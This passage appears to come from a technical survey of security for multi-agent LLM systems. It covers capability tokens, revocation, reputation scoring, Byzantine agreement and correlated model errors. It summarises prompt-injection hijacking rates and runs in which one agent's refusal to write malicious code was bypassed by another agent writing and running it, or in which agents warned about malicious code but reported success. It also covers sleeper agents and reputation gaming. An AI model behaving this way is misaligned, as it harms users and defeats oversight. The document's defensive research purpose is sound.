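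They tested three open-source frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The table shows how often the system ran malicious code.

| Framework and orchestrator | Hijacking through a web page | Earlier prompt injections | Direct request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | Not given | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
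| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The hijacking rates in the table are averages across models. They are approximate, because the paper's separate figures for each model give somewhat higher averages, between 48% and 77%. The models are also long out of date.

The agents' behaviour within the runs is more likely to carry over to newer systems. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In others, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. One agent's refusal therefore doesn't stop the system if another agent can do what the first refused to do.

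One defence is to restrict which agents may call which. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions at runtime, allows a delegation only if a rule covers that pair of agent types, and it limits the length of the chain. This would stop a web reader from calling a code runner directly, but not the attack by Triedman and colleagues if the orchestrator is allowed to call both. Permission therefore also has to depend on the task. For example, an orchestrator summarising a web page should not be allowed to call the code runner, because the task doesn't require running code.

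*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) derives such permissions from the user's request. A planner that has seen only the request and the list of tools produces a graph of authorised actions. A checker compares this graph with the agent's tool calls and with the source of each parameter. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) proves a related guarantee for a system in which only approved templates permit actions. If outside text cannot release a template, a hijacked agent has only a negligible probability of getting an action outside the released templates past the gate.

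These defences reduce the flexibility that makes an orchestrator useful. If a genuine error requires a tool that nobody foresaw, the system has to ask a person or fail.

### Can a right ever reach the wrong agent?

The access matrix is the standard way to record who may do what. It has a row for each active party, called a subject, and a column for each thing to protect, called an object.

| | Supplier file | Ledger | Account 7714 |
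|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Read | Read | Pay, grant |
| Coordinator | Read | | |
| Payments agent | Read | | Pay |

A column is an access list, which an object's guardian can check when a request arrives, and a row is the list of capabilities a subject holds. Both record the same rights, but a capability also identifies the object in the request, so it solves Hardy's problem.

The matrix changes as subjects pass on rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled these changes as commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights, and if so it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command that lets x give y the right to pay an account would be

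if *grant* is in M[x, account], then enter *pay* into M[y, account].

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a matrix cell that didn't contain it at the start. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a computer. Rights in the cells represent the contents of memory, commands carry out the program's steps, and a final command grants the given right only if the program stops. An algorithm that decided safety could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

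Proofs about particular systems are still possible. According to O'Reilly's computer security textbook (*Chapter 3. Foundational Results*), Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects the main result. They also showed that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a particular subject can gain a right to a particular object.

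Tripunitara and Li give an example of an easy case. If the only command that grants *read* requires the granter to have *read* already, and nobody has it at the start, then nobody can ever get it. Chains of delegation that only narrow rights are easy for a similar reason. Let A₀ be the set of actions the buyer allows the coordinator, and Aₖ the set that remains after k further delegations. If no delegation adds anything, then

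Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ A₀.

The company can find out whether any agent in the chain could ever pay account 9902 by checking only A₀. It doesn't need to predict what the agents will do, how many there will be or whether an attacker controls them.

The argument covers only one grant of authority at a time. Suppose finance lets an agent read the ledger and purchasing lets the same agent email suppliers. The agent can now send ledger data to suppliers, which neither department intended, even though each chain of delegation only narrowed the authority it passed on.

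### Building a macaroon

Attenuation means narrowing a right before passing it on. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) shows how to do this with a cryptographic function that takes little computation, without contacting the right's issuer. A macaroon is a token that carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a code that protects the list.

The function is HMAC, which takes a key and a text and returns a fixed-length code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can recover the key from the code. In a macaroon, each code is used as the key to compute the next one.

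Suppose that the company's payment gateway, which is ordinary code, holds a secret root key K. To issue the right to pay the supplier at most $60,000, it computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, "order 118")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "account = 7714")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ $60,000").

The gateway gives the coordinator the order number, the two conditions and s₂. It keeps K and doesn't give out s₀ or s₁.

After agreeing a price of $58,400, the coordinator narrows the right by computing

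s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount ≤ $58,400").

It gives the payments agent the order number, all three conditions and s₃, but not s₂. The payments agent adds a deadline:

s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "before 5 p.m. today").

It then sends the gateway its payment request with the order number, the four conditions and s₄. The gateway recomputes the whole chain from K. If the result matches s₄, nobody has removed or changed a condition. The gateway then checks that the payment meets all four conditions.

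| Attempt to widen the right | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The payments agent removes "amount ≤ $58,400" | It would need s₂, which it cannot compute from s₃ |
| The payments agent adds "account = 9902" | The account would have to be both 7714 and 9902, so no payment would qualify |
| The coordinator changes $60,000 to $90,000 | It would need s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂ |
| Either agent makes a new macaroon | It would need K |

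A condition can also require proof from another party, such as the finance department's approval service. Whoever adds the condition creates a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one for the approval service and one for the gateway. The approval service uses the key to issue a second macaroon, which the payments agent presents along with the original. The gateway can then verify the approval without contacting the approval service.

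One weakness that matters for the purchase is that the conditions are in plain text, so the coordinator can read the $60,000 ceiling, which it was never supposed to see. The company could instead write "amount within the ceiling for order 118" and have the gateway look up the figure, although each refusal would still reveal something about it.

The $60,000 limit also applies to each payment separately, so an agent could use the macaroon twice and spend $116,800. It could also give two helpers limits of $40,000 each. Each helper would have narrower rights than the original, but together they could spend $80,000. To enforce a total, the gateway has to record what it has already paid for order 118.

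Finally, anyone who holds a macaroon can use it. An attacker who steals the coordinator's copy gets its $60,000 limit, not the $58,400 limit on the payments agent's copy. A condition can tie the macaroon to a particular machine or login, but the gateway then needs a reliable way to identify that machine or login.

### Biscuit, token exchange and the Model Context Protocol

Giving each agent the user's own login token is simpler, but it can also give the agent privileges unrelated to its task. *CAPMAS* (2026), which uses macaroons for delegation between agents, gives the example of agents that handle projects and inherit the user's privileges in human resources. The main alternatives differ in who can narrow a right and who can check it.

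| | How an agent passes on less authority | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | It adds a condition, without contacting anyone | Only a service that has the root key |
| Biscuit | It adds a signed block, without contacting anyone | Anyone who has the issuer's public key |
| OAuth token exchange | It asks a token service for a new token | Services that trust the token service |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization | The standard provides no way to do this between agents | The server for which the token was issued |

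A service that can check macaroons can also forge them, because checking and forging both require the root key. This is acceptable inside the company, but the company would not want to give its root key to the supplier. Biscuit avoids the problem with public-key signatures. Biscuit also includes a small logic language, as *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes, so a token can carry facts and rules as well as simple conditions.

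*AIP* (2026) adapts Biscuit to chains of agents. The person or system that starts the chain signs a first block with the permitted actions, a budget in dollars, an expiry time and a limit on the number of delegations. Each agent then adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and describes the purpose. If a block widens any permission, the token fails verification. *InterSAGE* (2026), a competing protocol, compares sets of permissions instead of using a logic language.

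OAuth token exchange, a 2020 standard, fits more easily into companies' existing login systems. An agent presents its token to a central service and receives a new one for the next agent. The new token can record who is acting for whom. The service's policy sets how much authority the new token carries, and nothing in the token itself guarantees that this is less than before. The service must be reachable for every delegation, but this also lets it refuse if the buyer has cancelled the task.

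The July 2026 revision of MCP's authorization rules also builds on OAuth. Dantuluri and Sundi note that each token works only with the server it was issued for, so a dishonest server cannot use it elsewhere. But the rules provide no way to narrow a right each time one agent passes it to another, or to trace a chain of agents back to a person. Dantuluri and Sundi's tables are inconsistent about whether MCP partly covers revocation.

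Even correct rules help only if people apply them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, examined 7,973 live servers. Over 40% exposed tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers tested had at least one authentication flaw. Macaroons face a different obstacle because they have no official standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them.

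### Cancelling work that is already in the queue

Suppose the buyer cancels the order at 2 p.m., but the payments agent has already scheduled the payment for 4 p.m. Its macaroon is still valid at 4 p.m., because cancelling the order doesn't change the codes or the deadline. Stopping the coordinator doesn't prevent the payment either, since the payments agent no longer needs the coordinator.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a reference monitor that handles this case. It keeps a table of capabilities, each of which records

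G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the labels of the data it may move, O the permitted operations, S the permitted destinations, d the number of further delegations allowed, and r whether someone has revoked it. An agent can create a child capability only if

p′ lies within p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d,

where the marked letters belong to the child. When someone revokes a capability, the monitor also revokes everything derived from it. It checks the whole line of ancestors when an action runs, so the payment fails at 4 p.m. even though it was legitimate when the agent scheduled it. *AgentCap* similarly checks every link for revocation and never relies on an earlier result.

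A server that checks a Biscuit offline can't detect that it has been cancelled, so Biscuits, like RT credentials, benefit from short lifetimes. Birgisson and colleagues point out that macaroons take so little computation to create that they can last only seconds. With tokens that last ten minutes, a cancelled payment could still go through for up to ten minutes, and the agents would need new tokens all day.

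Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their monitor on five office workflows. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, followed injected instructions in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively, and the monitor blocked every resulting action. The monitor was certain to block them, because every attack requested something the capability didn't allow. The researchers therefore built 26 more attacks, most of which stay within the granted authority.

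| Defence | Attacks that leaked data, of 26 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing messages for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard prevented no more leaks than a plain list of permitted destinations, but it blocked ten other cases that the list allowed. Five involved an agent continuing after the user had cancelled the task, and five involved an agent sending the wrong data to a permitted destination.

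All three leaks occurred in a code-review workflow whose legitimate output is a public comment. They happened partly because the monitor in these tests relied on labels the untrusted agent declared. Elsewhere, the design requires trusted software to attach the labels and doesn't let agents remove them, which is safer.

The protection also depends on how narrow the first grant is. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination "for convenience", 30 of the original 45 attacks succeeded. Later narrowing cannot repair a first grant that was too wide, because a child agent may receive any authority its parent has.

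### How far a compromised agent can reach

Few agent frameworks come with these protections. Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the MCP authorization rules against eight requirements, including narrowing at each delegation, revocation and checks outside the model. By default, the three frameworks met none, and MCP partly met some. The audit was light, since the researchers ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and judged the others by reading code or specifications. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume otherwise.

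They then built a broker that issues a new, narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call. To measure its effect, they simulated 2,000 delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 actions with an ordinary token that granted everything, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

The 8,100 is the size of the environment they chose and the 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they delegated, so neither number describes a real company. Their company also sells a product of this kind. The more useful finding, which they also emphasise, is that a narrow token limits an agent to its task however large the system grows, whereas a general token becomes more dangerous with every tool a company adds.

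The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. However, a stolen token worked if the thief could also present the victim's machine identity, so the broker's security depends on the security of the system that issues those identities.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks the confused deputy, which they define as an agent that is authorised to take an action nobody intended. The broker does block attacks that aim for something outside the delegated task, but it can't stop misuse within the task, which their definition also covers.

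### Permitted actions that serve an attacker

Suppose one supplier offers the laptops for $58,400 and another offers the same model for $55,000. The first supplier's quotation contains text that causes the coordinator to ignore the cheaper offer. The payment goes to an approved account, within the limit and before the deadline, so every condition in the macaroon holds.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the missing property judgment integrity. If q is the user's request and d is the untrusted data, the decision J(q, d) should depend only on q and the parts of d that matter to the task. In its example, an agent that reviews scientific papers should not change a score because an author has hidden an instruction in the text to review the paper favorably. Code can't easily enforce this property, because somebody has to decide which parts of d matter. Relevant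 data may also be false, such as a supplier's claim about battery life when an agent is making a purchase.

Similarly, an agent that is allowed to read the ledger and email the supplier can copy the ledger's contents into an email. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this for monitors that decide by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and ancestry, and ignore a message's content and length. If such a monitor allows a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also allow a message with the same attributes that contains a secret, because it can't tell them apart.

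The proof applies only if both messages have the same label. If trusted software labels everything the coordinator has read, a message that contains the ceiling gets a stricter label than one that doesn't, so a monitor that checks labels can block it. The theorem therefore matters most when the legitimate message has to contain sensitive data, as in the code review.

### Why the company needs both checks

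Capabilities limit who may act and on what, while labels limit which data may influence an action or appear in it. Suppose the coordinator has one capability to order payments to any approved supplier and another to email suppliers. The company has endorsed the coordinator's choice of supplier, as described earlier.

| Attempted action | Capability check | Label check |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator orders payment to the chosen supplier's account on file | Allows | Allows |
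| An IT agent orders the same payment, using only trusted data | Blocks | Allows |
| The coordinator orders the payment after the buyer has cancelled | Blocks | Allows |
| The coordinator emails the ceiling to the supplier | Allows | Blocks |
| The coordinator pays another approved supplier because an email gave that account number | Allows | Blocks |
| The coordinator chooses the dearer supplier because of a manipulative quotation | Allows | Allows |

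Neither check stops the last action, because the company has agreed to let quotations influence its choice. The company could have code compare the prices, or ask a person to approve any order that doesn't go to the cheapest supplier.

The two kinds of check can share information. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji and Wu (2026) use a graph of information flows to decide which tool calls an agent may make. They report that this blocks several kinds of privilege escalation, including a multi-agent form of the confused deputy, with few false alarms.

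*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a simpler connection called a fence. The system revokes every tool that an injected instruction might call by the time an agent first reads untrusted data. A stricter version returns the tools only in a new session. In the purchase example, the coordinator would lose its right to order payments as soon as it opened the supplier's email, and the system would not have to track a label for each value.

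A fence also has to cover any right that can restore other rights. In one of the paper's examples, the system revokes approval for a dangerous command, but the agent can still edit its own settings. An injected instruction can then get the agent to restore the approval by editing those settings. The fence works only if it also blocks changes to the settings and turns off any automatic approval that the agent enabled before reading the untrusted data.

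## Deciding how far to believe other agents

Suppose the supplier's sales agent says that it has 40 laptops in stock when it has 12. The agent is entitled to make the statement, and the company's labels correctly record that it came from the supplier, but the coordinator cannot decide from these facts whether to believe it. The coordinator has the same problem with the company's own agents, since the reader may report a price of $54,800 when the price in the email is $58,400.

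Some formal models estimate an agent's reliability from its record. Others address how a group can reach a common decision when some of its members are faulty.

### Turning a record into an opinion

Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic in the late 1990s. It expresses an opinion about a claim, such as "the reader's next summary will be accurate", as four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1, and the base rate is the probability one would assign without evidence. Separating uncertainty from disbelief distinguishes an unknown agent from one with a mixed record, although a single probability might be 50% for both.

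After r good reports and s bad ones,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

*Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019) describes the constant 2 as a fixed amount of uncertain evidence. The constant matters less as reports accumulate. The expected probability that the claim is true is b + a·u.

Suppose staff have checked eight of the reader's summaries and found no mistakes. Belief is then 0.8, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.9.

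An agent can also form an opinion at second hand. Suppose the coordinator has never dealt with a courier's agent, but a logistics agent vouches for it. If the coordinator's opinion of the logistics agent is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and the logistics agent's opinion of the courier is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the discounting rule gives the coordinator

b = b₁b₂, d = b₁d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂.

If the coordinator's opinion of the logistics agent and the logistics agent's opinion of the courier each rest on eight good reports, the coordinator's belief in the courier is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and its uncertainty is 0.36. The coordinator would hold about the same opinion if it had received 3.6 good reports on the courier directly. A third link of the same strength would lower belief to 0.51. The rule assumes that the logistics agent is as good at judging couriers as it is at the work its own good reports were based on.

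When several agents have opinions about the courier, a fusion rule adds up their evidence. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) warns that this counts evidence twice if the opinions share a source. If two agents rely on the same eight good deliveries, the rule counts 16, which raises belief from 0.80 to 0.89 without any new information.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good report. In the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a language model counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the scores. The model therefore can't assign a high score directly, but it can still miscount the events.

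### EigenTrust and the second sales agent

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It gives each participant one score that takes everyone's experience into account. Each participant i divides its trust among the others according to how well they have served it, so that its shares cᵢⱼ add up to 1. The score of participant j is then

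tⱼ = (1 − λ) Σᵢ tᵢcᵢⱼ + λpⱼ.

An opinion counts for more if it comes from a participant with a high score. The formula's last term reserves a fraction λ of all trust for participants chosen in advance. Software starts with any set of scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

Suppose the company divides its trust equally between the sales agents of suppliers B and C, and each agent gives all its trust to the company. The company is the only participant trusted in advance, and λ is 0.2. Supplier C then registers a second agent, and C's two agents give all their trust to each other.

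| Participant | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| B's agent | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| C's agent | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| C's second agent | – | 0.26 |

C's original agent now scores almost three times as high as B's, although neither supplier has delivered anything new. Without the reserved fraction, C's two agents would end up with all the trust. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function, one that treats all identities alike, can rule out profitable Sybil attacks. Trusting some participants in advance breaks the symmetry, but the table shows that this alone does not make EigenTrust safe.

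### Good behaviour until the large order

A reliability score assumes that an agent's future behaviour will resemble its past. An agent that knows this can honestly deliver 98 orders of $200 each, which gives it an expected reliability of 0.99, and then take $58,400 for an order of laptops it never sends. The score falls only to 0.98 because the formula counts each order as one report, regardless of its value.

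A partial remedy is to give bad reports more weight. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger occurs. A quick check passes clearly harmless instructions, and a jury of other agents votes on the rest. Each vote is weighted by the juror's own trust score and stated confidence. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system replaces it with a clean copy.

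The researchers tested four agent frameworks with five older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolate an agent after any failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

DynaTrust therefore kept nearly all the protection of immediate isolation while disrupting ordinary work far less. But in a case study with 20 attacks over 100 turns, trust in the agent first fell at turn 7, and the system did not remove the agent until turn 69. Until then, protection depended on the checks of individual instructions. This delay may be acceptable for bad code that can be deleted later, but not for an irreversible payment. The method also assumes that most jurors are honest.

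### Fresh identities and borrowed reliability

An agent with a bad record can register again under another name, which researchers call whitewashing. An agent with 8 good reports and 12 bad ones has an expected reliability of 0.41, while a newcomer with no reports starts at the base rate of 0.5. The company could lower the base rate to 0.1 to remove this advantage, but an honest newcomer would need 16 good reports instead of 8 to reach 0.9. DynaTrust starts every agent with a trust score of 1.0, so it depends on somebody controlling who may join.

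Reliability on one task may also be a poor predictor of reliability on another. A supplier that always delivers keyboards on time may be bad at configuring laptops. Xia and Wang studied scores that depend on the skill a task requires, using published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Using the best overall agent for everything gave an average score of 0.743, and choosing the best agent for each skill raised it to 0.784.

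A company often has few results for a given skill, so it is tempting to borrow evidence from related ones. If an agent has an average score o₁ over n₁ trials of the skill in question, and o₂ over n₂ trials of a related skill, the estimate is

(n₁o₁ + βn₂o₂) / (n₁ + βn₂),

where β sets how much the related skill counts. For an agent that has never tried the skill in question, n₁ is 0, and both β and n₂ cancel. The estimate is simply o₂. One perfect result in note-taking therefore earns a perfect score for telephone tasks, however small β is.

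Xia and Wang simulated an attacker that exploited this. It was incompetent at telephone tasks but had a perfect record in note-taking. The shortfall in competence compared with the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of note-taking results made no difference, since one was enough. Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct results stopped this attack, but an attacker can get past that rule by first attempting a few telephone tasks, even if it fails them.

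The cancellation comes from this particular formula. In subjective logic, one borrowed result with a weight of 0.1 would raise expected reliability only from 0.50 to 0.52, because the fixed uncertainty term in the denominator doesn't cancel. Twenty-four such results would raise it to 0.77. An attacker would therefore need more results, but the company would still be relying on evidence about the wrong skill.

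### Why four agents can tolerate one liar and three cannot

A company can ask several agents and require them to agree, instead of scoring them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows when agreement is possible if faulty members may lie and tell different members different things. In the paper's story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

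Suppose the coordinator tells a finance agent and a purchasing agent either "order" or "wait". Finance hears "order", but purchasing reports that it heard "wait". Either purchasing is lying or the coordinator told them different things, and finance can't tell which. If purchasing is lying, finance must follow the honest coordinator and order, so it must order in both cases. By the same reasoning, an honest purchasing agent that heard "wait" must wait. A lying coordinator can therefore make two honest agents act differently.

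A third recipient solves the problem. The three recipients tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority of the three values. If one recipient lies, each honest recipient still has two correct values. If the coordinator lies, all three recipients are honest and hold the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

In general, a group with f faulty members needs

n ≥ 3f + 1

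members. Seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones. *SoK* gives the example of three malicious agents among seven, which exceeds the bound, so the guarantee no longer applies. Tolerating three would take ten agents.

The result assumes that messages arrive unaltered and unsigned, that recipients know who sent them, and that recipients can detect a missing message. With unforgeable signatures, members can detect a coordinator that sends contradictory orders, and the group can tolerate any number of faulty members. But in 1988 Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed that without known limits on delay, a group again needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures. Language models can take unpredictably long to answer, so a company should probably plan for 3f + 1.

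The bound is useful only if the company can limit f. It can't if a supplier may add as many agents as it likes, and *SoK* points out that claims about the fraction of faulty members mean little without rules on who counts as a member. Even in a closed group of seven, the agents may all become faulty at once if they run the same model and read the same malicious email.

### Agreement on a false value

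The Byzantine generals result guarantees only that honest members act on the same value. If every agent reads an email with a thief's account number and reports the number faithfully, the protocol will work correctly and the agents will agree on the thief's account. *SoK* also cites research in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false conclusion. For example, agents might accurately report three on-time deliveries and leave out the nine late ones.

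Language models also often fail to agree through conversation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had a stake in which number the group chose, and none was faulty.

| Condition | Runs that ended in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
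| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Merely mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. With one to four malicious agents added to eight honest ones, the attackers mostly prevented agreement and rarely brought about a false one. They could not even send different messages to different agents, the ability that creates the main difficulty in the Byzantine generals problem.

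Both models are small, and larger ones may do better. The experiment also tested whether models can improvise an agreement rather than use a proven protocol. Ordinary code can run such a protocol, and the models need only supply the values. The company would have to restrict those values to fixed fields, because code can't easily tell whether two differently worded summaries agree.

### Five opinions from one blind spot

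A majority vote can reduce honest mistakes, but only to the extent that agents make different ones. Suppose five agents check whether a quotation includes a warranty, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and four of the agents add nothing.

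Now suppose that each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but 5% of quotations mislead all five agents and their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 5.1% of cases, and adding more agents can't bring this below 5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the same kind of limit from a more general model, which it fits to the votes of 28 language models.

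Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

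Later studies convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n models into an effective number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This number stays below 1/ρ however many models a company adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had them choose the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used estimation questions.

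| Models | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 30 answers from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Three frontier models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Using models from three providers therefore gave little protection against shared mistakes.

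Unanimity among models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The majority was right on 72.0% of all questions, whereas a majority of independent votes would be expected to be right on about 94%. The questions included many on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number of independent models was also about two on a different test, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

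A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

The effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models in the table. They recommend measuring accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of questions with known answers before choosing a voting rule. None of these experiments involved an attacker searching for an input that misleads every model at once, so the correlations may understate the danger in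 a security setting.

A second source is more useful than a second model for checking whether the supplier has 40 laptops. Five models reading the same email can't settle the question, but a telephone call to the warehouse might.

### When a score may affect permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should depend on its reputation. Agents with low scores would face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with high scores would work with little intervention. This focuses scarce human attention on the agents the company knows least about. A single fixed limit is likely to be too strict for proven agents or too generous for unknown ones. The DynaTrust results also show the downside of treating every failed check as proof of malice.

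The argument for fixed limits is that an attacker chooses when to stop behaving well. An average over past behaviour doesn't bound the loss from the next action, and a higher limit lets the attacker gain more by waiting. A good score can also mislead when an agent relies on others. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who compromise a low-reputation agent and use its output to influence a high-reputation one. It also describes an approval agent that mistakes an upstream agent's confidence score for independent validation.

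For security, the argument for fixed limits is stronger, but it doesn't rule out scores. A company can allow an action x only if

the fixed policy permits x, and the agent's score is at least θ(x).

Like a model that can only veto releases, the score can then only withhold permissions, not grant them, so the company can work out the worst case without trusting the score. A false low score can still block legitimate work, and a rival supplier might submit bad reports to cause this. The company can also safely use scores to choose which approved supplier to ask first, or how many of the reader's summaries staff should check, as long as staff still check some when the reader has the best score.

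If the company wants good behaviour to earn a higher limit, it should cap that limit at a loss it can afford. If a supplier expects to earn $6,000 from future orders, the threat of losing them may stop it from keeping a $5,000 advance without delivering, but not a $58,400 one. Paying on delivery would remove most of this risk and would not require a score.

The evidence behind the score should also come from outcomes that the agent can't fabricate or predict. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner sets each agent's influence from its accuracy on ten questions with known answers, then updates it using a random 20% of later questions. The agents can't see or change the scores. A company could check a random sample of the reader's summaries against the original emails. An agent that is accurate on routine emails could still lie about an important one, so the company should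 not let the reader supply the account number even if its record is perfect.
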